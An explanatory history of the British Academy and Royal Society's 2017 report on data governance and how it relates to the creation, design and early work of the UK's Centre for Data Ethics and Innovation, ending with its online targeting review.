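# The British Academy and Royal Society's 2017 data governance report and the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

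## What the academies proposed in 2017

In a June 2017 report, the British Academy and the Royal Society called for an independent body to oversee how the UK governs data. Five months later the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Centre's chair later wrote, in the Royal Society's *Using data for the public good* (2020), that the academies' report had "helped set the wheels in motion". The Centre took on much of the work the academies had described but never became a separate legal entity. The government renamed it in February 2024 and broke it up in January 2025.

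Data governance means the laws, regulators, standards and practices that determine how organisations may collect, share and use data. The British Academy is the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, and the Royal Society is its counterpart for the natural sciences. In 2017 they published a 95-page joint report, *Data management and use: Governance in the 21st century* (the 2017 report). Its co-chairs were Ottoline Leyser, a plant biologist who led the Royal Society's science policy advisory group, and Genevra Richardson, a legal scholar and the British Academy's vice-president for public policy.

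The work began with a workshop on 26 July 2016, described in the British Academy and Royal Society's *Connecting debates on the governance of data and its uses*. That September, the academies' *Data Governance Call for Evidence* (2016) announced a "rapid review" of past and present cases of technology governance in a range of countries. Eighteen organisations and individuals replied, and the academies published their answers in *Submissions to our Call for Evidence*. Respondents included the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, the campaign group Privacy International, the UK Statistics Authority and the trade body techUK. Nearly half of the respondents came from health and medical research, and none was an individual company.

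### Why existing governance was failing

The academies thought the UK already had data governance in place. At the launch, the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017) said that existing arrangements provided much of what was needed, and attributed the problems to "clear gaps and too many silos".

One gap was that data protection law applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. In a letter to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, Leyser (2017) called it only a small portion of the law that bears on data-enabled technologies. She added that the boundary of "personal" was breaking down because new techniques make more and more information identifiable. Other regulators had mandates that touched on data, but each looked at its own part. Leyser listed the Competition and Markets Authority, the energy regulator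 Ofgem, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority.

The British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use* summarises a seminar that the academies held in October 2017, four months after publishing their report. In one case discussed there, a person signs up for a service that promises not to share personal data. The service uses the data to infer the person's preferences and sells those to another company, which can then work out a good deal about the person when they become a customer. Participants placed this case in a gap between data protection and consumer protection. The ICO could probably act against some versions of it, since an inference still linked to a named person can count as personal data. But data protection rules no longer apply once a company has anonymised its data, and participants noted that no body coordinated across the regulators.

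Data silos also delayed research. Ruth Gilbert, deputy director of the Administrative Data Research Centre for England, told the British Academy and Royal Society in January 2017 that her centre had been trying since November 2013 to link hospital records with school results. She said the Department for Education had approved the link more than a year earlier, but NHS Digital, which held the hospital data, still had not.

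An underlying problem was that governance rests on ideas of privacy, ownership and consent that suit an older sequence. An organisation collects data, processes it and then applies it, so a person can agree at the start to a known use. The Royal Society's *Data governance* (2020), a workshop report that restates the 2017 argument, explains that collection and use had become hard to separate, that innocuous data could yield sensitive insights, and that a dataset's origin might be unclear after several rounds of trading. The academies had also warned, in a passage quoted in the British Academy, Royal Society and techUK's *Data ownership, rights and controls*, that uncertainty about ownership could obstruct trade in data and leave people unsure of their rights.

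Asking for consent every time would not have solved this, because refusals that are each reasonable can together hide facts that matter to the people most at risk. The Academy of Medical Sciences gave the project an example. Researchers comparing the care of affluent and deprived women with breast cancer could at first read medical records without consent, but partway through the rules changed and they had to ask. When they reran the analysis on only the women who had agreed, they missed one of the main findings, that more women from deprived areas arrived with advanced tumours.

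### The principles

The academies first recommended a set of principles for everyone who governs data, with the promotion of human flourishing at the top. The British Academy's *The importance of governance in today’s data driven world* says this framing is deliberately broad, covering wellbeing and the need of individuals and communities to thrive, and that it should remind people during disputes that data exists to serve human communities.

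Four principles sit under it:

- Protect individual and collective rights and interests. Collective interests include goods such as the environment, which no single person can defend by withholding consent.
- Make trade-offs transparently, accountably and inclusively. Transparency alone does not suffice; somebody has to answer for the decision.
- Seek out good practices and learn from success and failure.
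- Enhance existing democratic governance. Data use should support democratic processes and come under democratic oversight, and enforcers should have powers and resources to match their aims.

These principles may do little to settle disputes. When Leyser gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 21 November 2017, Lord Fox asked whether the proposed body's main aim would be to harvest data or to protect patients. She replied that its primary objective was that data should promote human flourishing, according to the transcript in the committee's *Life Sciences and the Industrial Strategy* (2017). Both sides in a dispute over hospital records could accept that objective and still disagree. But the academies meant the principles as a framework for such arguments, and they wanted an institution to make sure that the arguments took place.

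### Three functions, mostly for others to perform

The second recommendation was for that institution. *Data management and use* (Leyser and Richardson, 2017) describes it as a body "to steward the evolution of the governance landscape as a whole". Stewardship here means watching over all of data governance and making sure that somebody fills the gaps, while regulators keep their existing roles. The academies divided governance into three functions, which they restated in 2018 in a response to a government consultation.

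To "anticipate, monitor and evaluate" means to consider alternative futures, manage risks, keep pace with change and review how well governance has performed. An organisation that took this seriously would need permanent research staff and information from regulators and companies about what they were doing.

To "build practices and set standards" is to improve sound practices and spread them quickly across sectors. Suppose a hospital finds a way to let researchers analyse records without taking copies away. A bank or a local council might want the same arrangement, but it takes people who know several sectors well to notice that the method would work there too, write it down in a form that others can use, and persuade them to adopt it.

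"Clarify, enforce and remedy" covers gathering evidence, debating and deciding, followed by the incentives, permissions, penalties and remedies that put a decision into effect. A well-staffed think tank could make a fair attempt at the other two functions, but it would have no power to impose the fines that this one can involve.

The stewardship body was to oversee these functions, while others performed most of them. According to the academies, those already doing such work included the ICO, the UK Statistics Authority, research funders, universities, the courts, industry bodies, professional societies and sector specialists such as the National Data Guardian, who watches over the use of patient data in England. The body would check that somebody was carrying out each function, recommend how to fill any gaps, and act itself only where nobody else could. Leyser described the same process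 to the Lords, saying the body would find areas that were working badly and bring together the right people to put governance in place. For the company that sells inferred preferences, the body might have called in the ICO and the consumer regulators, recommended which should take on the problem, and checked a year later whether it had.

### Six qualities

The academies also listed six qualities that the body would need. One was independence from industry, civil society, academia and government, so that people would trust it on contentious questions. Read literally, this requirement rules out both a team inside a ministry and an offshoot of the academies.

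Independence depends heavily on another quality on the list, that the body be durable and visible, with enough time to build trust and legitimacy. In British government, an arm's-length body is a public body that the government funds but that runs separately from a ministerial department. This separation helps protect what it says. If the body also has a statutory footing, an Act of Parliament sets out its existence and duties, so ministers alone cannot abolish it. Without one, ministers could close it after it published an unwelcome report. The six qualities do not mention arm's-length status or a statutory footing, but an organisation probably could not keep its independence for long without both.

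To be deeply connected to diverse communities, the body would need to talk with the public as well as with the companies and officials who already take part in consultations. The Academy of Medical Sciences had reminded the project that neglecting this could damage public trust, as happened after care.data, NHS England's scheme for sharing patient records. The body also had to be expert "across and beyond disciplines", meaning it would recruit practitioners as well as lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists.

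Tight coupling to decision processes is the most demanding of the six. The academies wanted the body to shape both agendas and their implementation, and wanted decision-makers to refer to it, formally or informally. Regulators might, for example, have a legal duty to consult it. Informal influence would depend on ministers valuing its advice, which would give the body a reason not to annoy them. The list therefore contains a tension between closeness to government and independence from it.

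Last, the body was to focus on British problems, while learning from other countries and trying to influence thinking abroad.

### The comparison with the embryology authority

The academies cited the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which oversees fertility treatment and embryo research, as a precedent. The British Academy's *Data governance* recounts that after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation, a commission under the philosopher Mary Warnock examined the ethical and social questions and recommended the authority, which has given independent and trusted advice ever since. Participants at the October 2017 seminar also thought that the HFEA, by acting early, had steered a debate that could have ended in a backlash, and that the science had gone ahead.

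The HFEA is also an example of both legal devices. Parliament created it by statute in the 1990 Act, and the UK government classes it as an executive non-departmental public body, a kind of arm's-length body. It still has ties to ministers. The Secretary of State appoints its members, and a framework agreement published by the health department (DHSC, 2026) sets out how the department and the HFEA work together on governance and money.

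The comparison fails on power. The UK government's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023) shows that the HFEA is a regulator. It licenses clinics, and a clinic that loses its licence has to stop its licensed work, so clinics have good reason to listen to its advice. The academies' body would have had no such power over anyone, and it is difficult to imagine what it could have licensed, since almost every organisation in the country handles data. The British Academy conceded part of this when it called data potentially the more complicated case, because data use affects everybody every day and people's views of it vary with the purpose. The HFEA also entered a field that had no statutory regulator, whereas the data body would have had to work alongside several.

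### What the report left open

The academies were less clear about the body's powers than about its virtues. They listed "enforce and remedy" among the functions it would oversee, but the Royal Society said in its launch statement that the body would "provide clarity and propose solutions where tensions arise", which suggests an advisory role. The statement also gave the body the task of stewarding the ICO and others without replacing them. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive and a member of the working group, went further, presenting the body as a way to anticipate and prevent risks from artificial intelligence.

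This description could fit many different organisations. In *Privacy Discourses and a Data Governance Stewardship Council* (2017), Kieron O'Hara of the University of Southampton used privacy as a test case and distinguished seven levels at which the body might work. If it checked whether companies kept data private, it would resemble an ombudsman, with powers to demand information and make spot inspections. If it defended social norms, it would protect what citizens can reasonably expect. At the level of politics and morality, it would share its role with Parliament and the press. O'Hara thought law and regulation the least likely level, because there the body would usurp the courts and the ICO. The academies had not chosen a level, and he advised picking one or two so that the body's lines of control would be clear.

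Others saw a danger in this. *Charting Regulatory Stewardship in Health Research* (Laurie, Dove and colleagues, 2018) welcomed the idea of stewardship but warned that it could add to the burden on researchers unless its advocates defined how it would complement existing regulation. In the Lords, Baroness Neville-Jones predicted that a body without a specific mandate would "get drowned by the authority of the Information Commissioner". Lord Patel, who chaired the committee, thought it a pity that the report had not described what the body should be or do, when a data protection bill was already before the House and time to amend it was running out.

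Leyser defended the vagueness as deliberate. She told the committee that if anyone could list exactly what needed doing, doing it would be relatively straightforward, and that the body was for problems nobody had thought of yet. She admitted that this was "fundamentally wishy-washy" and offered "flexible" as the better word. This is a fair argument against a fixed list of tasks, but a weaker one for leaving open the body's legal form, its funding and its right to a reply from regulators, none of which depends on knowing how technology will develop. On 29 November, a week after the Chancellor had announced the Centre in the Budget, Leyser wrote to Patel that its exact form and functions should be a matter for political and public debate, as the report had outlined.

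## Earlier proposals and the evidence for the report's influence

Other organisations had proposed a national body for data ethics well before the academies published their report in June 2017, and the government had already agreed in principle to one version. The report may still have affected when ministers acted and what kind of body they set up.

### The proposals of early 2016

In November 2015 the Royal Statistical Society held a workshop with 28 people from government, universities and business to discuss a possible Council of Data Ethics. The United States had a Council for Big Data, Ethics and Society, which its National Science Foundation had helped to set up, but the UK had no equivalent. Participants thought a council could help to seek a public mandate for using data. The society then put the idea to a House of Commons inquiry into big data, according to its *RSS evidence on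 the use of algorithms in decision making* (2017).

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took up the idea in *The big data dilemma*, published on 12 February 2016. It recommended a Council of Data Ethics within the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The committee was worried, among other things, that a new European data protection regulation seemed to let organisations re-use old data, and perhaps identify the people it described, by invoking "legitimate interests" or "public interest". It saw arguments on both sides and thought the government should take a clear public position. The council would then address the continuing problem of balancing privacy, anonymisation and security against public benefit.

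In the same month Geoff Mulgan, chief executive of the innovation foundation Nesta, gave a talk at the Turing Institute that became a proposal for a Machine Intelligence Commission. Nesta described this as a public institution that could "interrogate, inspect and influence technological development", which suggests a more powerful body than the academies later had in mind. Mulgan argued that the public would not trust new technologies without such institutions. He cited human fertilisation as a field that had earned trust, and genetically modified crops and personal health data as fields where a lack of trust had held back progress. Sixteen months later, the academies also used human fertilisation as a precedent.

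### The council that ministers accepted

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published the government's response to the MPs on 26 April 2016. The government agreed with the proposal for independent oversight and said it would "consider how a Council for Data Science Ethics should be established". It called the Turing Institute "well placed to play a leading role" but did not commit to putting the council there. In the press, Robertson (2016) went further in *Cabinet Office backs calls for clearer ethics framework on big data*, writing that the government was going to set up the council and that people expected it to sit within the institute. Nicola Blackwood, the committee's chair, also welcomed the response as an acceptance.

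The council was not set up, and on 12 October 2016 the committee repeated its call in a report on robotics and artificial intelligence. The report also asked for a standing Commission on AI at the Turing Institute. The academies had already begun their own review. On the day the committee's report came out, the Royal Society (2016) said it hoped the review would help the government in "forming arrangements for governance" of AI and data use.

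Ministers took up the offer, at least in their reply to the committee, which appeared on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The committee later recounted, in a report on algorithms from the UK Parliament, that the government had said in this reply that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working in this area. A day after the reply, the Royal Society (2017) published a statement in which Leyser and Richardson welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expertise. The Royal Statistical Society was still telling MPs in April 2017 that a council would be helpful, a year after ministers had agreed to one.

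The academies' review may therefore have delayed a new body before helping to create one, because it gave ministers a respectable reason to wait. It also put the academies in a stronger position than Nesta or the statisticians, since the government had told Parliament that it was looking to the academies' work. In May 2018 the MPs complained that the 2017 report had covered important principles of data protection but "did not tackle algorithms more generally". They noted that more than two years had passed since their predecessors asked for an oversight body, and looked to the planned Centre to take on the issues.

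### The manifesto pledge

The Conservative Party launched its election manifesto on 18 May 2017, and Engadget's *What the Conservative election manifesto means for UK tech* (2017) covered its technology policies the same day. medConfidential's *A first look at the Manifestos* reproduces the manifesto's page 79 pledge to "institute an expert Data Use and Ethics Commission". The commission would advise "regulators and parliament on the nature of data use" and on "how best to prevent its abuse", with the aim of "a sound ethical framework for how data is used".

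The Royal Society and the British Academy released their report on 29 June, six weeks after the manifesto. The academies may have influenced the manifesto before they published anything, because their review had been public since September 2016 and ministers knew about it, but no document from the period shows this. The wording of the pledge also suggests that it drew on the earlier proposals. The statisticians and the MPs had both asked for a council of data ethics, whereas the academies wanted a body to steward data governance, and the promised commission and the eventual Centre both had "ethics" in their names.

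### From publication to the Budget

On the day the report came out, the digital minister, Matt Hancock, told BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that data technologies needed "strong governance". Research Professional News reported that he backed the idea of a body to advise the government on ethical issues in data use. His party had already promised a commission in May, so his support is weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind, but the report did give him an occasion to repeat the commitment after the election.

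A short exchange in the House of Lords on 10 July is more informative. Baroness Harding asked when the government would set up the commission promised in its manifesto. The minister, Lord Ashton of Hyde, replied that he could be more specific about timing after consulting various groups and looking at the reports, "particularly the Royal Society and British Academy report". According to the Hansard text in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 10th July 2017* (2017), he also said that the government had not yet been specific about the commission's structure, function and remit. Ministers had therefore promised a commission but not yet planned it, and Ashton singled out the academies' report as something they would study first.

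He had no obvious reason to flatter the academies, and he spoke four months before the announcement. But he was under pressure to name a date, and a report the government still had to consider gave him a convenient reason not to.

The academies had recommended the body in general terms, and on 16 October they held a seminar to explore its priorities across different sectors. Their record includes papers from fourteen organisations, among them the Open Data Institute, the Law Society and Digital Catapult. The Royal Statistical Society also contributed a paper, having sent evidence to the academies' review in 2016, so the people behind the earlier council helped develop the later proposal.

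Participants worked through examples from health, cities, consumer services and national security. They wanted the body to look ahead for ethical problems. They also thought the principles of data protection, such as fairness and accountability, could apply to non-personal data, including data from smart meters and autonomous vehicles. One suggestion was to develop codes of practice, like those of the Advertising Standards Authority, separately from the regulator. Participants thought the UK should attract companies through sensible regulation rather than minimal regulation. Ministers later made a similar case for the Centre. But the academies finished their note of the seminar only after the Budget, and it contains no sign that officials had used the discussion to draw up the announcement.

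During the Lords committee stage of the Data Protection Bill, ministers rejected Lord Stevenson's proposal for a data ethics code that the Information Commissioner would enforce with fines. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords propose a data ethics code of practice*, Ashton answered that the commissioner "is not a moral philosopher" and that the government would set up an expert advisory body. The academies had also wanted a separate body alongside the Information Commissioner's Office, but the manifesto had also proposed one.

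The Chancellor announced the Centre in the Budget on 22 November, the day after Leyser gave evidence to the Lords, so her appearance is very unlikely to have prompted it. The British Academy and Royal Society summarised the announcement in their seminar note, writing that the Centre would help people innovate with AI and data safely and ethically. Five days after the announcement, the government's Industrial Strategy White Paper put the investment at £9 million and described a "world-first advisory body" that would review existing governance and advise the government.

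The emphasis had shifted since May. The commission proposed in the manifesto was to advise regulators and Parliament, and its tasks were to include preventing abuse. The Centre was to advise the government on how to make innovation safe and ethical. The academies may have contributed to this change, since they had argued throughout that good governance would help people benefit from data. Ministers could also have taken the new emphasis from their own industrial policy, which treated AI as a source of growth.

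### Who can claim the credit

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's June 2018 consultation paper, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, states that the Centre "evolves from a manifesto commitment on data ethics" and from wider calls for a new body. A footnote lists three of those calls in this order: the academies' report, *The big data dilemma* and the Royal Statistical Society's *The Opportunities and Ethics of Big Data*.

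That order is weak evidence of the report's influence, because the academies' report was also the newest of the three. The page references are stronger evidence. The department cited 24 pages of the academies' report and one page of each of the others, which suggests that the academies had developed the case for a new body at much greater length. But the footnote is a list of people who had asked for something similar, and officials could have compiled it after the decision.

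Several of those organisations claimed some credit for the Centre. Nesta wrote that the government was implementing Nesta's 2016 proposal by creating it. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS responds to consultation regarding new data ethics centre* mentions that the society had been campaigning for a council since 2016. The British Academy called the Centre "in part a direct response" to the academies' recommendation. All three had an interest in appearing influential, and the British Academy's claim of partial influence fits best with the government's account. In another statement, the British Academy welcomed the Centre "following our joint recommendations last year", which is accurate about the timing whether or not the recommendations led to the Centre.

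A week after the Budget, Leyser wrote to Lord Patel that the new body "reflects our recommendations" (Royal Society, 2017). Her letter shows that the academies recognised the Centre as the kind of body they had asked for, although she called it only "a helpful step" and expected that much work would be needed to make it effective. The resemblance does not establish that the government was following the academies, and Leyser had reasons to stress it, since she was co-chair of the project and hoped to help shape the Centre.

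The remark that the report "helped set the wheels in motion" comes from Roger Taylor, the Centre's first chair, who wrote it for the Royal Society in July 2020. He may not be a much better witness than the academies, even though he ran the Centre. The government announced his appointment in June 2018, seven months after the Budget, so he was not describing a decision he had taken part in as chair. He was also writing as a guest on the Royal Society's website to welcome one of its publications, and would naturally have been generous.

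Taylor's remark is believable mainly because ministers had said similar things earlier. In January 2017 they pointed to the academies' review when MPs pressed for a council, and in July they said they would look at the report before deciding when to set up a commission. The report therefore probably strengthened an existing commitment and affected when the government acted on it. It is harder to say what would have happened without the report, but ministers had accepted the principle of a council in 2016 and promised a commission in 2017, so they would probably have set up some advisory body anyway, perhaps later and with less thought about its relationship to existing regulators.

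The evidence that the report shaped the Centre's design is weaker. In an annex to the consultation, the department credited 14 reports and initiatives with providing "an important foundation for the design of the Centre". They include the academies' report and the Royal Society's separate report on machine learning. Four of the 14 appeared after the Budget, so the list cannot explain the decision to create the Centre. The department did not say which ideas it had taken from which report.

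Some ideas can still be traced. Leyser's letter lists "data trusts" among the subjects on which the Centre was to help set standards. The department credited this framework for sharing data to Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti's October 2017 review of the AI industry. The academies' influence is most plausible in the plan for the Centre to look for gaps across the whole "governance landscape" while existing regulators kept their powers. The department's proposed roles of anticipating problems and promoting good practice also resemble two of the three functions in the 2017 report. In their reply to the consultation, the British Academy and Royal Society wrote that the plans "mirror many of the aspirations" in their 2017 report. However, they had proposed very little about the legal form or funding of such a body.

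## The Centre set up in 2018, compared with the proposal

The British Academy and Royal Society had left ministers to decide the new body's location, funding and status. In June 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published a plan for the Centre, with draft terms of reference, and consulted on it for twelve weeks. In a statement from the Royal Society (2018), Leyser said she was pleased to see the Centre "start to take shape". More than 100 organisations and individuals replied. On 20 November DCMS responded to them, named the Centre's board and issued the final terms.

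### Three roles beside three functions

The department wanted the Centre to be an adviser with three roles: to "analyse and anticipate", to "agree and articulate best practice" and to "advise on the need for action". The department ruled out a regulatory role because the UK already had regulators for the activities that rely on data, so any new legal powers would probably belong with them.

"Analyse and anticipate" is close to the academies' "anticipate, monitor and evaluate". The Centre was to commission research, watch for new technologies and review existing regulation for gaps, which is much of what the academies meant by stewardship. The department gave less attention to evaluation, proposing a general assessment once a parliament, whereas the academies wanted somebody to reflect continually on how well governance was working.

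The Centre's function to "agree and articulate best practice" is even closer to the proposal's "build practices and set standards". The department suggested voluntary codes of conduct, accreditation schemes and training for organisations that use data, and it wanted the Centre to identify good practice in one sector that others could adopt.

The department kept only the early part of the proposed "clarify, enforce and remedy" function, which ran from gathering evidence to penalties and remedies. The Centre would work out how law and guidance could keep pace with technology, publish recommendations to government and give regulators expert support. Its terms did not cover whether anyone enforced the rules or whether people who had suffered harm could get a remedy. The academies' body would not normally have imposed fines either, but it would have had to notice when nobody had the power to impose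 them.

Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, raised this problem when Margot James, the digital minister at DCMS, presented the Centre to the Commons. Onwurah described a taxi service that charges people more when their phone battery is low, and a recruitment service that favours men for better-paid jobs. She said such cases needed "regulation and enforcement", not an ethical investigation. James replied that a forthcoming White Paper might lead to legislation on some of them. The Centre could have studied the taxi service and advised a regulator, but its terms did not include checking that passengers got refunds.

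### The academies' reply and the question of powers

The British Academy and Royal Society answered the consultation jointly, with help from the group behind the 2017 report. They praised the plans in general and wrote that the Centre's three roles mirrored their own three functions. This comparison was generous, because the plan did not include enforcement or remedies. They did not mention the omission, although they had set out "clarify, enforce and remedy" in full earlier in the same response.

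They approved of giving the Centre a statutory footing without regulatory power, because a regulatory role might put organisations off engaging with it. They added that experience might show a need to legally require regulators to consult the Centre and take account of its recommendations. Their model for this was a provision of the Digital Economy Act 2017 that requires bodies to consult the Office for National Statistics before changing their data collection.

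The academies had not clearly asked for regulatory powers in 2017, so this was not clearly a retreat, though some readers of their report would have seen it as one. The technology news site Future Intelligence had described the proposed body as an authority "with powers to act if needed". But the Royal Society's launch statement had left existing regulators in place, and in November 2017 Leyser told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the body would not be "responsible for governance across the system". If anything, the academies' suggestion about regulators was now firmer. In 2017 they had asked only that decision-makers refer to the body "formally or informally", and now they were considering a legal duty.

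The academies conceded more on independence. Their response repeated that the body should be independent of government, but they did not object to the department's plan to sponsor the Centre and make its chair accountable to the Secretary of State. They may have expected legislation to solve this. They noted that the prospect of a statutory footing would affect how others treated the Centre from the start. That effect could last only as long as people believed the legislation was coming.

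The academies' clearest criticism concerned the public's role. The department had mentioned citizens' juries and opinion polls, but the academies wanted public dialogue to rank higher among the Centre's objectives and people to have an open way to raise issues with it. The Academy of Medical Sciences, in its *Response to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport's consultation* (2018), also asked for continuing dialogue to be a specific objective and warned that communication without active partnership would lack credibility.

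### From the draft terms to the final ones

The department described its changes to the plan as limited. The lines on commissioning research, reviewing regulation, scanning for new technologies and shaping international standards hardly changed. These did:

| Subject | Draft terms, June 2018 | Final terms, November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Engage the public, along with industry, civil society and regulators, in consultation and dialogue | Engage citizens and consumers to understand the range of attitudes in society |
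| Ethical principles | Set high-level principles for the deployment of data and AI | No such line |
| Frameworks | Develop legal frameworks for effective and ethical uses of data and AI | Identify and assess frameworks for sharing data |
| Skills | Consider measures to build capacity among data users | Advise on measures to build capability |
| International agreements | No such line | Find opportunities to influence them |
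| Parliament | Report regularly on whether regulation of data and AI is adequate | No such line |
| The Centre's own future | No such line | Review its functions and assess which of them need legal powers |

The academies had asked for dialogue with the public, in which people can challenge the question as well as answer it, but the new wording called for a study of attitudes, which only requires recording what people think. The change was only partly a loss, since citizens now had a separate line, and the department said elsewhere in its response that the Centre had a critical role in "facilitating, shaping and informing public debates". However, it refused to let the Centre run the large education campaigns that a minority of respondents had wanted.

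In 2017 the academies had recommended ethical principles first, before recommending a new body. The department deleted the line about principles from the Centre's terms without explaining why, so the Centre had no instruction to adopt the academies' principles or write its own. Some respondents had urged the Centre to build on values already in UK and international law, which may have made a new set look unnecessary. Neither version of the terms mentions human flourishing, though both require the Centre to consider how its advice would affect the UK's attractiveness to investors in data-driven technology.

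The change in how the Centre would report to Parliament is harder to judge. In her letter to Lord Patel, Leyser had hoped that Parliament would play "a robust role" in scrutinising the Centre, and respondents to the consultation repeatedly asked for it to report to Parliament. The department removed the direct duty to do so but added an annual report, which the Centre would submit to the Secretary of State, who would lay it before Parliament. This report would mainly cover the Centre's own recommendations and progress. The wider question of whether regulation was adequate moved to a separate published assessment, due at the end of the Centre's interim phase and periodically after that.

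The department also agreed to respond to the Centre's recommendations faster. In June it had offered to do so once a year, but respondents wanted something quicker, and it promised to answer substantive recommendations within six months. The new deadline did more than any other change to bring the Centre nearer to the body "tightly coupled to decision processes" that the academies wanted, but it was not set in law, and ministers could still reject the advice.

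### The Ada Lovelace Institute and the longer view

The academies did not expect the Centre to do everything they had proposed. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, was setting up a separate body, first called a Convention and later the Ada Lovelace Institute. The foundation committed £5 million over five years. Both academies were founding partners, along with the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Statistical Society, the Wellcome Trust, techUK and others.

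Leyser's letter to Lord Patel had already assigned nearer-term issues to the Centre, because it had links to government and could advise on legislation, while the Nuffield body would take "a long-term view on fundamental issues". The academies repeated this division in their response to the consultation, assigning known or anticipated challenges to the Centre. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) likewise thought that "readily identifiable" issues should mainly concern government, regulators and practitioners, while it would work on long-term research and deliberation "from a position of independence".

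Under this arrangement, the Centre would be close to decisions and the institute would be independent of government. This offered a way to avoid the tension between those two qualities, both of which the academies had wanted in a single body. But the institute would do the long-term research, and ministers had not committed to responding to its findings.

The department also wanted the Centre to respond to longer-term issues. The academies welcomed this, although they said in the same response that the institute should take the longer view. The Academy of Medical Sciences said it was unclear how the Centre would fit with the institute's horizon scanning. In the ICO's *The Information Commissioner's response* (2018), the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, suggested "long-term foresight" as one of the gaps that the Centre could usefully fill.

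### A crowded field

Denham's larger concern was overlap with her own office, the ICO. The Data Protection Act 2018 already gave her a duty to advise government on protecting people's rights when organisations process their data, and she did not want the Centre's advice to affect that duty. She asked to see its recommendations in draft. She also warned that if the Centre gained a power to demand information, that power might conflict with the ICO's powers and affect the ICO's investigations.

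But she also saw a role for the Centre on questions that data protection law didn't cover, a gap the academies had identified in 2017. A company might anonymise its data completely and still use it in ways that significantly affected individuals, and she welcomed help with such cases from a body with expertise in ethics. Her response is good evidence that there was work for the Centre to do, because she was the regulator with the most to lose from a rival.

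Some MPs were impatient with the growing number of organisations. Liam Byrne, speaking for Labour, counted twelve regulators and advisory bodies that already had some oversight of the internet and called the Centre the thirteenth. Philip Hollobone, a Conservative, asked which public body the minister would abolish to make room for it. James answered that the need was new. In its written response the department said the Centre would be the "authoritative source of advice to government" on governing data and AI, and told it to publish a strategy by spring 2019, including any formal agreements with other organisations. This left the Centre to negotiate how to divide responsibilities with the ICO, the Alan Turing Institute and two bodies ministers were also creating, the AI Council and the Office for AI.

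### Ethics paired with innovation

Respondents also disagreed about the Centre's purpose. Some businesses thought the plan put too much emphasis on ethics and too little on innovation. Some charities and academics worried that a body with close links to industry might be unable to challenge unethical practice.

The department replied that ethics and innovation support each other, because clear ethical guidelines give companies the confidence to invest and the public the confidence to use the resulting products. This argument is plausible where distrust holds a technology back, as it did with care.data, but it does not help when people would object to a profitable use of data if they understood it, such as a taxi fare that rises as the customer's phone battery runs down. The department accepted that conflicts of interest could arise, particularly over data sharing, and expected the Centre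 to bring the different sides together.

The academies were closer to business on this than might be expected. They supported the pairing but noted that there was "sometimes a tension". They also complained that many of the department's six proposed themes, including targeting, fairness and liability, focused on problems, and they wanted more about opportunities, such as better use of data by national and local government.

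In the House of Lords on 21 November, Lord Maxton suggested that the Centre's name was the wrong way round, since innovation would drive the ethics. Lord Ashton, the minister speaking for DCMS, called the tension a good one for the Centre to consider. The philosopher Baroness O'Neill objected that phrases such as "data ethics" ultimately mean nothing, because ethics is about what people do. She asked for the Centre's analysis to be rigorous. Ashton agreed with her and pointed to the professional philosophers on the board, including Luciano Floridi of the University of Oxford.

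### An advisory committee inside the department

The Centre began as an advisory committee of DCMS, based in London and staffed by the department's civil servants. DCMS funded it from the £9 million announced in 2017, which had to last three years. The chair had to agree the work programme with the Secretary of State every year, and the government had already chosen the first two subjects: the use of data to shape what people see online, and bias in algorithmic decisions.

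Ashton argued that the Centre could still be independent, because once the minister had agreed the programme, "what the centre says will not be up to him". That protects a study's findings, but a minister who expected an awkward answer could still decline to agree to the study. The Centre of 2018 was therefore much less independent of government than the body the academies had proposed. James came close to conceding this when she told MPs that the Centre "will become independent".

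The Academy of Medical Sciences had suggested drawing the Centre's funding from various sources and sectors, since relying on one could affect how independent the Centre appeared. It also wanted assurances that a statutory footing would not compromise the Centre's independence. Most respondents saw less risk in legislation. Many thought it would strengthen the Centre's independence and authority, and there was considerable agreement that legislation should follow a trial period.

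The government gave two reasons for starting the Centre without legislation. The issues were urgent and legislation would take time, and a trial would show which functions were useful and which needed legal powers, such as a power to request information. As far as Ashton knew, the Centre did not have that power. Asked about the contrast with the HFEA, he said that much of the thinking on embryology had come before the science, whereas AI was already in use and "a moving target". However, the Warnock commission also began its work after IVF was in use. His argument for moving quickly was still reasonable, and the academies also thought that any statutory powers should reflect the Centre's first years of experience.

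The promise of legislation became more conditional between June and November. The department said in the consultation paper that it would seek a statutory footing "as soon as possible", possibly as an arm's-length body, which would need separate approval. Its response changed this to "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", subject to approvals and space in the legislative timetable. SCL's trade press article *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018) wrongly describes the Centre as already "on a statutory footing".

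In February 2019 Taylor told MPs that a lack of legislative time would delay the change until at least 2020, Research Professional News reported. He hoped to address it early that year, but in 2021 ministers told Parliament that they no longer planned to make the change.

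## What became of the Centre, 2019 to 2025

For its first two years the Centre worked much as the 2018 plan had described. Its staff grew from 3 in 2018 to 46 in 2021, and its annual budget rose from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22, according to the two-year review the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport released in July 2021. By then the Centre had published 12 reports, including reviews of the two subjects ministers had chosen for it.

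### The two reviews

In February 2020 the Centre published its review of online targeting, which covered the systems that decide which adverts, posts and videos a person sees. The Centre concluded that there were too few ways to hold the major platforms to account for these systems' effects on society. It recommended that a regulator oversee the systems themselves, rather than particular categories of content, and have powers to demand information and audit algorithms. It also wanted Ofcom to be able to give researchers secure access to platforms' data.

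In July 2021 the Centre wrote that the government had adopted the "spirit" of these recommendations in its draft Online Safety Bill. The draft was weaker than the recommendations on research, since it would only require Ofcom to investigate how to improve researchers' access.

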